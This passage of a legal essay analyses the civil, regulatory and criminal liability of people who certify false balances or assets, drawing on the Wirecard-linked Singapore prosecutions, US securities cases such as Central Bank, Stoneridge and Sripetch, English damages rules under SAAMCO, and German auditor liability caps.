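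In September 2025 the court convicted him on all 13 charges. It found that he had meant to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries or its auditors, and had issued the letters to keep his business relationship with Marsalek, Bellenhaus and James O'Sullivan, a British client of Citadelle. A company can be deceived by letters that its own executives asked for, because other people there also rely on them and may not know what their colleagues have arranged.

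The prosecutors' argument about the auditors is convincing. An auditor asks for a balance to learn what it is, so someone who knowingly sends a false one must intend the auditor to believe it. That person need not know why the company wants to mislead its auditors. In this respect, the Singapore charge was easier to prove than aiding and abetting in an SEC case, where the SEC must connect the signer's knowledge or recklessness to the other party's violation.

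O'Sullivan had used Citadelle to set up and administer some 30 companies. He and Marsalek were old friends and business partners, according to court documents. Prosecutors said he passed instructions from Marsalek and Bellenhaus to Shanmugaratnam, and had him sign five of the false letters in March 2017. O'Sullivan claimed that someone had hacked his email and Telegram accounts and sent the messages. The court rejected this and convicted him of abetting the falsification by instigating those five letters, although he neither owned nor ran the firm that issued them.

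In January 2026 the court sentenced Shanmugaratnam to ten years in prison and O'Sullivan to six and a half. Both said they would appeal against their convictions and sentences, so the convictions may still change. Alkhatib (2026), in *Briton sentenced to jail in January over Wirecard-linked offences has bail revoked*, reported that O'Sullivan's appeal was still pending in March. A judge had just sent him back to custody as a flight risk, after prosecutors said his phone contained images of two passports and evidence that he had looked into accommodation in Vanuatu.

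### The director who did not check

Shanmugaratnam's brother, Thilagaratnam Rajaratnam, also signed false letters about Wirecard's money, but prosecutors did not accuse him of knowing they were false. According to NDTV, he agreed in 2014 to become the sole director of Strategic Corporate Investments for S$500 a month. His brother told him he would only have to sign documents and take instructions from O'Sullivan's team. He thought the company did e-commerce, and he did not try to find out more.

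Strategic received more than €54 million from Wirecard between December 2014 and September 2015, supposedly to hold in escrow for planned acquisitions in Brazil and Panama. The money then went to other parties. From March 2016 to April 2018, Shanmugaratnam prepared seven letters stating that Strategic still held up to €54 million, and Thilagaratnam signed them without checking. Shanmugaratnam later sent them to Wirecard's auditors and others.

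In early 2024 a court sentenced Thilagaratnam to four weeks in jail for failing to use reasonable diligence as a director. His lawyers had said he was negligent and asked for a fine of S$5,000. He could have found out the letters were false by checking his own company's bank statements.

His offence depended on his duty as a director. An employee who signed the same letters but was not a director would not have had that duty, so the case does not establish that every careless signer is a criminal.

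It is less clear whether the letters would amount to deceit. Thilagaratnam could argue that he trusted his brother and honestly believed the letters, in which case *Derry v Peek* would protect him. The opposing argument is that he had no belief about the balance and signed whatever his brother gave him. Lord Herschell's definition includes people who do not care whether their statement is true. A court would have to decide what he believed, and his complete lack of interest in the company suggests indifference more than trust. He also wrote as the director of the firm that supposedly held the money, so readers would assume he had checked the balance. As in *Ultramares*, falsely claiming to know it could itself be fraud.

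To prove reckless aiding and abetting, the SEC would also have to connect Thilagaratnam's recklessness to Wirecard's fraud. He did not know that Strategic had received Wirecard's money or why Wirecard wanted the letters. But he should have questioned seven letters about tens of millions of euros from a company that paid its only director S$500 a month. The SEC's case would be stronger if someone had warned him or he had noticed that the letters contradicted the company's records. If he had seen an empty bank account and signed anyway, his position would have been much closer to his brother's.

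### The auditor accused of keeping quiet

Olayinka Oyebola is a Nigerian accountant whose firm audited the operating subsidiary of three US companies. According to the SEC's *Olayinka Temitope Oyebola and Olayinka Oyebola & Co. (Chartered Accountants)* (2024), the companies and the businessman who controlled them, Mmobuosi Odogwu Banye, created several fake audit reports bearing Oyebola's signature and included them in documents filed with the SEC. The agency alleged that Oyebola and his firm learned about the fakes and deliberately did nothing.

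The SEC would have had a harder case if it had alleged only this silence. Someone whose signature has been forged has not made the forged statement, and English law does not normally treat silence as deceit. In an aiding and abetting claim, the defence could argue that doing nothing is not assistance. The SEC could answer that an auditor who stays silent to protect a client's fraud helps it succeed, especially if the auditor has a professional duty to speak. King & Spalding's *SEC Suspends and Federal Court Fines Nigerian Audit Firm and its CEO* (2025) notes that, according to the complaint, Oyebola and the firm failed to report the misconduct to the client's audit committee, the PCAOB or the SEC.

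The complaint also alleged that Oyebola lied to the auditor of one of Mmobuosi's US companies about whether certain bank records were genuine and where they had come from. King & Spalding's *SEC Files Aiding and Abetting Claims Against Auditor and Firm in S.D.N.Y* (2024) records a separate charge over this conduct, for helping Mmobuosi break the SEC's rules against lying to auditors. The alleged lie is stronger evidence of assistance than the silence, because it could have stopped another auditor from uncovering the fraud. It also makes an innocent explanation for the silence less plausible.

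On August 11, 2025, a federal court in New York entered judgments against Oyebola and his firm, who had consented without admitting or denying the allegations. The court ordered each to pay $100,000 and permanently barred both from further violations of the securities laws. Two days later, the SEC suspended them from practising before it as accountants, though they can apply for reinstatement after six years. Because they settled and the complaint alleged both silence and lies, the case does not establish whether silence alone would make an auditor liable.

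Suppose a custodian discovers that a borrower has been showing lenders a forged letter on the custodian's letterhead. If a lender asks and the custodian says the letter is genuine, the custodian has itself made a false statement and could be liable for deceit. If nobody asks and the custodian says nothing, a claim against it is much weaker, unless a contract or regulation required it to speak or it stayed silent to help the borrower. The custodian would be safer telling every lender it knows of that it did not write the letter. Bank of America did much the same when it disowned the forged Parmalat confirmation.

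## Who may claim, and for how much of the loss

Private investors cannot sue for aiding and abetting under federal securities law, so people who lost money on Royal Ahold's shares could not bring the claim that the SEC brought against Joseph Grendys. They would have had to show that he himself deceived them through a letter they had never seen.

### Why US investors cannot sue everyone the SEC can

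The Supreme Court set this limit in *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994). A public authority in Colorado had sold $26 million of bonds to pay for works at a property development. The terms required the land securing the bonds to be worth at least 160 percent of the debt. Central Bank, the trustee for the bondholders, received an appraisal from the developer that showed land values almost unchanged since 1986, although local property prices were falling. The bank's own appraiser thought the figures were optimistic and suggested an independent review. The bank agreed to delay the review until after a second batch of bonds was sold, and the authority defaulted before the review was finished.

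Buyers of $2.1 million of those bonds sued Central Bank for aiding a fraud and lost, five to four. The Court held that section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main federal ban on securities fraud, covers only people who make a misleading statement or commit a deceptive act themselves. It reasoned in part that an aiding claim would let investors recover from someone whose statements they had not relied on.

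Investors then tried to sue suppliers for the suppliers' own deceptive acts. In late 2000 the cable company Charter Communications was about to miss its cash flow target. It arranged to pay two suppliers, Scientific-Atlanta and Motorola, an extra $20 for each set-top box, and they returned the money by buying advertising from Charter. Charter booked the advertising as revenue, which inflated its results by about $17 million. To deceive Charter's auditors, Scientific-Atlanta wrote a letter falsely blaming the price rise on higher production costs, and the companies backdated contracts.

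In *Stoneridge Investment Partners v. Scientific-Atlanta* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled for the suppliers because investors had relied on Charter's published accounts, while the suppliers' documents had gone only to Charter and its auditors. Charter alone had decided how to record the transactions. Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that Charter could not have inflated its revenue without the suppliers' deception. The majority worried that liability would spread to everyone a dishonest company does business with. That worry is a reasonable ground for protecting a supplier that merely sells boxes at an odd price, but a weaker one for protecting a supplier that writes a false letter for an auditor to read.

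*Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) concerned a firm that had helped write misleading prospectuses for investment funds it managed. The Court held that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement, including whether and how to communicate it, "makes" the statement. On this reasoning, a custodian that signs a false balance letter makes a statement to the auditor, but the company makes the separate statement to investors when it publishes its accounts.

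A person can be liable for knowingly spreading a false statement that someone else made. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed two potential investors that a client had more than $10 million in "confirmed assets", although he knew that the client had written off nearly all of its assets two weeks earlier. Lorenzo's boss had supplied the text, so under *Janus* Lorenzo had not made the statement. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Court held that he had nevertheless taken part in a fraudulent scheme by knowingly sending it. The SEC, which brought the case, did not have to prove that anyone relied on the email, but a private investor would. A certifier that knowingly sends a false letter directly to investors therefore risks claims from both the SEC and the investors, whereas one that sends it only to an auditor usually risks a claim only from the SEC.

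### Named experts and claims under state law

Section 11 of the Securities Act, which the Supreme Court interpreted in *Omnicare*, gives investors a much easier claim against some certifiers. If the registration statement a company files names accountants, engineers, appraisers or other professionals, with their consent, as having prepared or certified part of it, they are liable for false statements in that part. Investors do not have to prove intent or, in most cases, that they read the document. The professionals can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe what they wrote. They can also reduce the damages by proving that something other than the false statement caused the securities to fall in value.

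An auditor whose opinion appears in the registration statement is covered, but a bank whose balance confirmation stays in the auditor's files is not, because nobody has named the bank as an expert. Investors must also show that their own securities came from the offering made under that statement, which is difficult if older shares were already trading.

State law fills some of the gaps. An investor or lender can sue for fraud or negligent misrepresentation under the tests described earlier, and many states let private claimants sue people who knowingly helped a fraud. Oregon's securities statute goes further by making anyone who materially aids an unlawful sale of securities liable unless they prove that they did not know the relevant facts and could not reasonably have found them out. But a 1998 federal statute blocks most state-law class actions for misrepresentation involving nationally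 traded securities, so many small investors would have to sue separately. That limit matters less to a bank that made a single large loan, which would normally sue under state law anyway.

### How much of the loss the certificate caused

Suppose a lender advances $70 million on assets that a custodian has carelessly certified at $100 million. Only 40 percent of them exist. The borrower then fails, prices fall by 40 percent, and the lender recovers only what it gets from selling the assets. Ignoring interest and costs, the lender's position is as follows:

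| | If the certificate had been true | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Assets at the time of the loan | $100 million | $40 million |
| Assets after prices fell | $60 million | $24 million |
| Loss on the $70 million loan | $10 million | $46 million |

The lender must first prove that it relied on the letter. If it approved the loan and paid out the money before the letter arrived, the letter did not cause the loss. The letter need not have been the only reason for lending, but it must have affected the decision.

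A court then asks what the lender would have done if the custodian had reported the true figure. If the lender would have refused the loan, the careless certificate caused the whole $46 million loss. But if the lender always lends 70 percent of the value of the assets, it would have lent $28 million on the real $40 million, and lost $4 million when the assets fell in value to $24 million. In that case the certificate caused only $42 million of the loss.

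English law further limits the claim to the loss that results from the certificate being false. The rule comes from *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague* (1996), usually called *SAAMCO*. Lord Hoffmann imagined a doctor who carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is sound. The mountaineer goes on an expedition he would otherwise have avoided and is hurt in an accident that has nothing to do with his knee. The doctor is not liable, because the accident would have happened even if the knee had been sound. Similarly, the lender would have lost $10 million even if every certified asset had existed. It lost the remaining $36 million because the certificate was false.

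Lord Hoffmann's arithmetic could give the lender more than $36 million. One lender in *SAAMCO* had advanced £11 million on a property valued at £15 million but worth only £5 million. The market then fell, the property sold for less than £2.5 million, and the lender lost about £9.75 million. Lord Hoffmann treated the missing £10 million of security as a fixed sum, so the lender could recover its whole loss, which was smaller. By the same method, the lender here could recover its entire $46 million loss, because the custodian's error was $60 million. But this assumes that the missing assets would have kept their value while the real ones fell, so $36 million is a better answer to Lord Hoffmann's question when a certificate is wrong about how many assets exist.

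In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), the UK Supreme Court said that courts should start with the purpose of the certifier's duty, and ask whether the loss would still have occurred had the statement been true only as a cross-check. Grant Thornton had carelessly told the society that it could use an accounting method that would keep swings in the value of its interest-rate swaps out of its accounts. When the error was discovered, the society no longer had enough capital to meet its regulator's requirements, and it had to close the swaps early at a cost of more than £32 million. The Court held Grant Thornton responsible because the society had asked for the advice to find out whether it could safely hold the swaps. The society had also been careless, which halved its damages to about £13.4 million.

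A custodian asked only to count assets would therefore not normally bear the risk that their price falls. If the lender had asked whether it was safe to lend $70 million against the assets, it would have a better claim for the other $10 million.

A certifier that lied has less protection. In *Smith New Court v Scrimgeour Vickers* (1996), the House of Lords held that a fraudster must pay for all the loss flowing directly from the transaction, even if unforeseeable. A custodian that knowingly signed the false letter could therefore owe the lender the full $46 million if the lender would otherwise have refused the loan. US securities law makes no such exception for fraud in private claims. Under *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), even an investor alleging deliberate fraud must prove that the misstatement caused the economic loss, and losses from a general fall in the market do not count.

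### Sharing the loss with an insolvent borrower

The borrower is usually more to blame than the certifier but has no money left. Suppose a court finds the careless custodian 25 percent responsible for the $36 million loss and the insolvent borrower 75 percent responsible. Under joint and several liability, the lender can collect the full $36 million from the custodian, which then has a worthless claim against the borrower for $27 million. Under proportionate liability, the custodian pays only $9 million.

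| Rule | Custodian pays | Lender bears |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $36 million | $10 million |
| Proportionate | $9 million | $37 million |
| Proportionate, with the largest federal top-up | $13.5 million | $32.5 million |

The top-up comes from the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. In private claims under the 1934 Act, defendants who did not knowingly break the law generally pay in proportion to their responsibility. If one defendant cannot pay, each of the others may have to pay extra, up to half of its own share. Investors with little wealth who lost a large part of it get fuller protection. These rules do not govern an ordinary lender's negligence claim. On such a claim, English law would generally make the custodian jointly and severally liable, while the rule in the US varies by state.

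Proportionate liability seems fairer to a certifier that made a small mistake. But lenders ask for certificates partly because they do not trust borrowers, and under this rule the lender bears most of the loss when the borrower is dishonest and insolvent.

### The German cap

Germany limits the amount directly. Section 323 of the Commercial Code makes an auditor who breaches its duties liable to the audited company and, in some cases, its affiliates. After the Wirecard scandal, a 2021 reform raised the limits for each audit:

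| Audited company | Ordinary negligence | Gross negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Company with securities on a regulated market | €16 million | No cap |
| Other banks and insurers | €4 million | €32 million |
| Any other company | €1.5 million | €12 million |

The cap does not protect an auditor that acts intentionally, and a contract cannot reduce the auditor's liability further. The cap answers Cardozo's worry about liability in an indeterminate amount and makes the risk easier to insure. However, the auditor of a listed company pays no more for a €5 billion loss than for a €16 million one unless its negligence was gross.

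The older rule that applied to EY's audits of Wirecard limited liability to €4 million per audit of a listed company, even for gross negligence. If each year from 2014 to 2018 counted as one audit, negligence would have cost EY at most €20 million. Wirecard's shareholders claim up to €8.5 billion, according to tagesschau's *Dämpfer für Zehntausende Wirecard-Kläger*, but section 323 does not give shareholders a claim in any case.

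### Wirecard's investors and EY

The shareholders are unlikely to recover money from Wirecard itself. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that deceived shareholders rank behind ordinary creditors. Haufe's *Wirecard* puts the insolvent company's assets at about €650 million. Registered claims, including the shareholders', total €15.4 billion, according to *Wirecard Newsletter 76* (2025) from SdK, an investors' association. If all the claims are valid, ordinary creditors will get about 9 cents per euro and shareholders nothing. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, denies the criminal charges against him and was still awaiting a verdict in November 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026). Few people expect him to have money left for investors, so the shareholders have concentrated on EY, which is solvent and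 calls their claims unfounded.

About 8,700 investors had sued by February 2025, and another 19,000 had registered claims without suing. German law allows model proceedings, in which one court decides questions common to many investors' cases while the individual suits are on hold. The model claimant was a bank employee who had lost half a million euros on Wirecard securities.

That month, the Bavarian Supreme Court (BayObLG) excluded the claims against EY from the model proceedings, which covered only claims about false public information to the capital market. The court reasoned in *Teil-Musterentscheid v. 28.02.2025* (2025) that an auditor does not itself communicate its opinion to the market and has not taken on the job of doing so. Wirecard's management had published the opinion with the accounts. A Munich appeal court (OLG München) had taken the opposite view a year earlier in *Aussetzung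 von Individualklagen im Hinblick auf Wirecard-KapMuG-Verfahren* (2024). The Bavarian court's reasoning, like that in *Janus*, was based on who controlled publication, but the court decided only which procedure the investors could use.

dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) reported in October that the Federal Court of Justice has since rejected appeals by more than a thousand investors. Investors can still sue EY separately for breaching its audit duties. The model claimant's lawyers welcomed the decision because the suspended suits can now resume. According to Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach Rechtsanwälte's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), investors who had only registered a claim have three months to sue. The lawyers hope to finish all the cases in 2027.

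They also acknowledge in their press release that, according to the Federal Court of Justice, EY is liable to the investors only if it intentionally harmed them in a way contrary to public policy. Carelessness is not enough, but German courts can find intent if an auditor realised that harm was possible and accepted it, and extreme recklessness can be evidence of that. Investors who prove intent would also avoid the cap.

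The lawyers call the evidence against EY overwhelming. According to a court judgment reprinted in WPK Magazin (2026), the journal of the German auditors' chamber, an auditor appointed to investigate found "serious failures" and could not understand how EY had approved the 2016 accounts without reservation. His findings support an allegation of gross negligence, but investors need evidence of what EY's auditors knew or suspected. EY can point out that others deceived it too, including Shanmugaratnam with his false escrow letters.

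EY's working papers may help settle the question. In December 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ordered EY to give Wirecard's insolvency administrator information and access to its files, according to heise's *Wirecard scandal*. The administrator represents the insolvent company, and the order does not give shareholders their own right to see the papers.

A bank that had lent money to Wirecard sued the company's auditor over the loan, and a court suspended the suit to wait for the shareholders' model proceedings. In February 2026 the Federal Court of Justice held that the suspension was wrong because the bank was suing as a lender and not as an investor, according to Glade Michel Wirtz's *Anwendungsbereich KapMuG* (2026). The bank could therefore continue its case without waiting, but it still has to prove that the auditor is liable.

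## Sanctions imposed by regulators and criminal courts

Regulators and prosecutors can act against a certifier even if no lender or investor sues it. Besides taking money from it, they can bar it from practising, remove its control of its business, or have it imprisoned.

### Fines, profits and losses

Suppose an accountant charges $30,000 for a false certificate, spends $5,000 on the work, and causes investors to lose $2 million. Restitution would repay the $2 million. Disgorgement would take only the accountant's $25,000 profit. A civil penalty is a fine, and its size depends on the statute.

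The SEC can ask a federal court for civil penalties under section 21(d)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act. For an individual, the Act originally allowed up to $5,000 for each violation, $50,000 if it involved fraud or reckless disregard of a regulatory requirement, and $100,000 if that conduct also caused or risked substantial losses to others. These limits rise with inflation, and a court can exceed them if the defendant gained more from the violation. Joseph Grendys, who confirmed a false $3.2 million debt to Royal Ahold's auditors, agreed to pay $25,000, according to the SEC (2013). He paid no disgorgement. He stood to gain mainly a customer's goodwill, which is hard to value.

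Santos, Postal, the firm that misreported its custody examinations, gave up $25,800 in profits from the work and paid $3,276.76 in interest and a $15,000 penalty. Its partner Joseph Scolaro paid another $15,000, bringing the total to about $59,000. By comparison, an SEC judge ordered the president of the firm's client to give up $671,367 that he had taken. A certifier's profit is normally just its fee, so disgorgement will rarely cover much of what investors lost unless the certifier shared in the stolen money.

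The CFTC can also seek restitution under section 6c of the Commodity Exchange Act, which lets a court order a defendant to repay losses that its violation proximately caused. The CFTC used this power against First State Depository, a Delaware company that stored gold and silver for customers. Its owner, Robert Higgins, also ran a metals dealer, Argent, which paid customers a monthly fee to borrow their silver coins. First State sent the customers regular reports showing the coins in their accounts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Order for Final Judgment by Default* (2023) records that one group of customers should have had more than 537,000 coins at First State. After the CFTC sued, searchers found 2,500. Some boxes were empty, and others held a slip of paper stating how much metal should have been inside.

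First State had also told customers that its insurance covered about $400 million of assets, though the limit never exceeded $100 million. Customers who asked for proof received certificates of insurance.

An accounting firm found that as much as $112.7 million of assets was missing. The court ordered Higgins and his two companies to repay that amount and to pay a $33 million penalty. It found that they knew the reports were false or acted recklessly. Because Higgins had not answered the lawsuit, the court took the CFTC's allegations against him as true. A jury later convicted him of fraud, however. The order lets customers enforce the repayment themselves and sue for more, but the CFTC warned in its announcement, *Federal Court Orders Two Delaware Companies to Pay Nearly $146 Million* (2023), that victims may recover nothing if the defendants lack the money.

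Higgins had taken the assets, so his gain and his customers' loss were closely related. An outside inspector who knowingly signed the same reports for $10,000 would have gained far less than the customers lost. Disgorgement could take no more than that fee, but restitution could cover all the losses that the inspector's reports had proximately caused.

### Limits on the SEC's power to take money

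Until 2024 the SEC could seek penalties either in a federal court or before its own administrative judges, who sit without a jury. In one administrative case, the SEC imposed a $300,000 penalty on George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager accused of fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trials for the kinds of claim that common-law courts used to hear. The SEC must therefore go to a federal court to fine someone for fraud if that person contests the case. According to SCOTUSblog, the ruling covers only claims and remedies with a counterpart in the common law, such as fraud and a financial penalty.

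Since *Jarkesy*, a certifier that the SEC accuses of lying can insist on a jury trial before it pays a penalty. It can still settle, as Santos, Postal did in 2016. Few firms would pay for a jury trial to avoid a $15,000 fine, so *Jarkesy* probably matters most when the SEC wants a large one. It is less clear whether the SEC can still impose a penalty in-house for breaking a technical rule, such as the rules on accountants' independence, which have no obvious common-law counterpart.

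In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court limited SEC disgorgement to a defendant's net profits and required that the award be for the victims. Ongkaruck Sripetch, who had run frauds involving at least 20 penny-stock companies, challenged a disgorgement award of more than $4.1 million, arguing that there were no victims because the SEC had not shown that any investor had lost money. The Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* on June 4, 2026, holding that someone can be a victim if the defendant violated their legal rights, even if they lost nothing.

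Justice Gorsuch gave the example of a man in Kentucky who charged tourists to visit a cave. About a third of it lay under his neighbour's land. The neighbour had no way into the cave and had lost nothing, but a court in 1936 awarded him a third of the profits. By the same reasoning, a custodian paid to sign a false letter could not keep its profit just because the borrower repaid its investors. The SEC will still recover little from most certifiers, because the ruling does not change how the agency measures their gain.

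After *Liu*, Congress gave the SEC an express power to seek disgorgement. The SEC argues that under this power it no longer has to connect the profits to particular victims and may keep the money for the government. *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement* (Campbell, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Court's decision left these important questions open.

The Supreme Court also did not decide in *Sripetch* whether a defendant facing disgorgement can demand a jury. Justice Thomas, who agreed with the result, wrote that Congress had turned disgorgement into a legal remedy that requires a jury. Patterson Belknap's *Supreme Court Reaffirms Disgorgement in Sripetch, But Jury Question Looms* (2026) treats this as the next dispute. If Thomas's view prevails, the SEC will need a jury in contested cases both to fine a certifier and to make it give up its fee.

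The US Chamber of Commerce also raised the problem that some violations may not infringe any investor's rights. For example, an accountant who breaks the independence rules but certifies accurate figures could argue that there is no victim to receive the profit. The Court left this problem for another case.

The SEC has ten years to seek disgorgement if the violation requires knowledge or recklessness, and generally five years otherwise.

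### The right to practise

Section 4C of the Exchange Act and the SEC's Rule 102(e) let the agency formally reprimand (censure) an accountant, or suspend or bar the accountant from practising before it. A suspended accountant cannot work on public companies' audits or financial reports. The SEC can sanction accountants who acted knowingly or recklessly. It can also sanction careless accountants for a single highly unreasonable mistake, if they should have known to take extra care, or for repeated unreasonable conduct that shows a lack of competence. The SEC does not have to show that the accountant owed a reader a duty of care or that anyone lost money.

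The firm Santos, Postal could apply to return after one year and Scolaro after five. Five years without this work would probably cost a partner who did much of it far more than Scolaro's $15,000 penalty. *Jarkesy* does not directly prevent the SEC from suspending accountants in its own proceedings, because a suspension is not a financial penalty.

The SEC can also impose these sanctions without finding that any certified figure was wrong. The SEC's *Audit Firm Settles Charges for Violating Auditor Independence Rules* (2018) reports that Holthouse Carlin & Van Trigt, a US accounting firm, helped prepare the accounts it audited in 57 audits of private funds under the custody rule and six audits of broker-dealers. The firm accepted a censure and a $300,000 penalty without admitting the findings, and agreed not to perform these audits, or any other assurance work that SEC rules require, for a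 year.

On March 31, 2023, Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in the Wirecard audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the audit firm €500,000 and five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. It also barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest entities, a group that includes listed companies. The law does not allow the regulator to name the firm, but Reuters' *EY fined, banned from some audits in Germany over Wirecard scandal* (2023) noted that Wirecard's annual reports name EY as the auditor.

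According to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023), the regulator did not formally decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently. Wirecard's shareholders must prove intent to recover from EY, so the decision does not settle the hardest part of their case.

The fine was the highest the law allowed at the time of the audits, according to Steinman's *Auditor must pay* (2023). dpa-AFX's *EY wächst in Deutschland trotz Wirecard-Sanktionen leicht* reports that EY's German business had revenue of about €2.7 billion in the year to June 2025, so the fine was only about 0.02 percent of one year's revenue.

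The ban was more serious, and EY said it had lost revenue because of it. But EY could keep and renew its existing audits, which Steinman said included eight companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index. EY's German revenue still grew by 2.3 percent that year. The ban ran until March 2026, three years after the decision, which fits Steinman's report that it would begin only once the decision was final. The insurer Allianz has since decided to propose EY as its auditor for 2027.

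### Control of the business

A court can issue an injunction ordering a certifier not to break the law again. Grendys's injunction forbids only what was already illegal, but if he violates it, the court can punish him for contempt without a new case about the violation. The injunction did not affect who ran Koch Poultry.

The CFTC filed its complaint against First State on September 27, 2022. Two days later, nine months before the final judgment, the court authorised a freeze on the company's assets and appointed a receiver to take over its premises and operations. Such an order may help a custodian's customers more than a later fine, because it stops the owner from removing whatever is left. The receiver's stock-take also revealed how much was missing.

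In its final judgment, the court permanently barred Higgins from registering with the CFTC or trading in the markets it regulates. It also appointed the National Futures Association, the derivatives industry's self-regulatory body, as "Monitor" to collect the restitution and distribute it to customers. The role does not include supervising anyone's business.

Holthouse's settlement came closer to supervision. To return to the work it had given up, the firm had to hire an independent compliance consultant for three years and certify to the SEC that it had followed all of the consultant's recommendations. The consultant, like most certifiers, would work for the business it was checking, but the SEC's involvement reduces that conflict of interest because the firm could not simply ignore unwelcome advice.

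### Prison

Higgins received the longest sentence. After an eight-day trial, a jury convicted him of mail fraud, wire fraud and income tax evasion. *Precious Metals Depository Owner Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Delaware, 2025) reports that a federal judge sentenced him, at age 69, to the legal maximum of 65 years on June 17, 2025. He had stolen from customers for at least a decade, so his sentence is weak evidence of the penalty for a false certificate alone.

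The Citadelle case is a better guide because the charges concerned only the false letters. Section 477A of Singapore's Penal Code allows up to ten years in prison for each charge of falsifying accounts. The Singapore Police Force announced R. Shanmugaratnam's sentence, which was ten years in total for all 13 letters. The Star's *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (2026) reports that he and James O'Sullivan still face three other charges between them.

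### The cases compared

| Certifier | Statement | Fault found | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Grendys | Customer's rebate debt of $3,184,275 | None; settled without admitting the SEC's allegations | $25,000 penalty and injunction |
| Santos, Postal and Joseph Scolaro | Client assets were with a qualified custodian, and the firm had carried out certain checks | Untrue statements and improper professional conduct; not admitted | About $59,000 in total; suspensions of at least one and five years |
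| Holthouse | Audit reports that required independence | Lack of independence; not admitted | $300,000 penalty, censure, one year without the work, consultant as a condition of return |
| EY in Germany | Clean audit opinions on Wirecard for 2016 to 2018 | Breach of professional duties; no decision on intent or negligence | €500,000 fine and two-year ban on new public-interest audits; separate fines for five auditors |
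| First State and Robert Higgins | Customers' metal was in storage and fully insured | Knowledge or recklessness; jury later convicted Higgins of fraud | $112.7 million restitution, $33 million penalty, receiver and trading bans; 65 years for Higgins |
| R. Shanmugaratnam of Citadelle | 13 letters about money held for Wirecard | Intent to defraud; appeal filed | 10 years in prison |
| James O'Sullivan, who signed nothing | Instigated five of those letters | Abetting the falsification; appeal filed | 6.5 years in prison |
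| Thilagaratnam Rajaratnam | Seven letters about up to €54 million | Lack of reasonable diligence as a director | Four weeks in jail |

The Citadelle and Strategic cases show how much a signer's state of mind can affect the sentence. Two brothers signed false letters about Wirecard's money over the same period. The one who knew his letters were false was sentenced to ten years, and the one who did not check was sentenced to four weeks. The amounts in their letters also differed, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference in their sentences.

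The SEC accused Grendys of knowingly sending a false letter to auditors, so his state of mind does not explain why he paid only $25,000. His case involved one letter and a much smaller sum, and he settled with the SEC, which cannot imprison anyone. A certifier's punishment therefore depends heavily on whether a prosecutor takes up the case. The table covers too few cases, from three countries, to show what a typical certifier should expect.

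It also gives private claimants only limited help, because Grendys, Santos, Postal and Holthouse admitted nothing. A lender suing any of them would still have to prove its own case.

### Who can be reached

A regulator can take away an auditor's registration or a custodian's licence, often on proof of carelessness alone. But an auditor can give up the licence first. The German regulator investigated twelve auditors over Wirecard. Seven handed in their licences, which by law ended their cases without any finding. They could no longer work as licensed auditors, but they avoided a fine and a public decision about what they had done. The regulator noted that its decision does not prevent civil claims or criminal charges, which do not depend on a licence.

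An unlicensed signatory can face only a lawsuit or a prosecution. Grendys sold chicken and had no professional licence for the SEC to suspend. Higgins and his companies had never registered with the CFTC, so it had no registration to revoke. It could still sue them, because the ban on fraud in commodity sales applies to anyone, registered or not. The order against Higgins barred him from registering, which he had never done. Customers could have found out that First State was unregistered by searching the public register, as the CFTC advises, but they would not have learned from it that the silver was missing.

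A regulator's power to act also depends on what the certificate covers. The SEC needs a connection to securities, and the CFTC needs one to commodities or derivatives. If an inspector falsely certifies the machinery securing an ordinary bank loan, neither agency may have a case. The bank could sue, and prosecutors could charge a general offence such as wire fraud, but the prosecutors would have to prove intent. A merely careless inspector with no licence might face no public sanction.

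National borders also limit these powers. The SEC could suspend the Nigerian accountant Olayinka Oyebola from practising before it, but it cannot stop him from auditing companies with no connection to US markets. Singapore has convicted both defendants in the Citadelle case, but Jan Marsalek, who supplied the wording for the first three letters, is still a fugitive.

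## Whether a certifier should pay without fault

Most claims against a certifier require proof that it was at least careless, and much of that proof is in the certifier's own files. Section 7-203 of the Uniform Commercial Code is an exception. Under it, a US warehouse operator must compensate a lender or buyer who relied in good faith on its receipt if the goods are missing or misdescribed. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Liability for Nonreceipt or Misdescription* (2014), does not require carelessness, which lawyers call strict liability.

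Suppose a bank lends $700,000 against a receipt for 1,000 tonnes of soybean oil. The borrower defaults, and the tank turns out to hold 100 tonnes of oil floating on water. The bank has to show that it relied on the receipt and how much it lost because the oil was missing. It does not have to find out whether the operator's inspector was lazy, corrupt or skilfully deceived.

The bank cannot recover if it already knew about the missing oil, or if the receipt conspicuously stated that the operator did not know what it had received. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 7-203* (2014) gives "said to contain" as an example of suitable wording. The statement must be true. An operator that took in 100 sealed drums can write "100 drums, said to contain soybean oil", and is then liable for the number of drums but not for the oil. An operator that measured the oil itself cannot use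 those words to avoid liability.

Operators therefore have some choice about how much risk to take. They can charge more for a firm receipt and less for a qualified one. The lender can see which it is getting before it lends.

### The salad oil tanks

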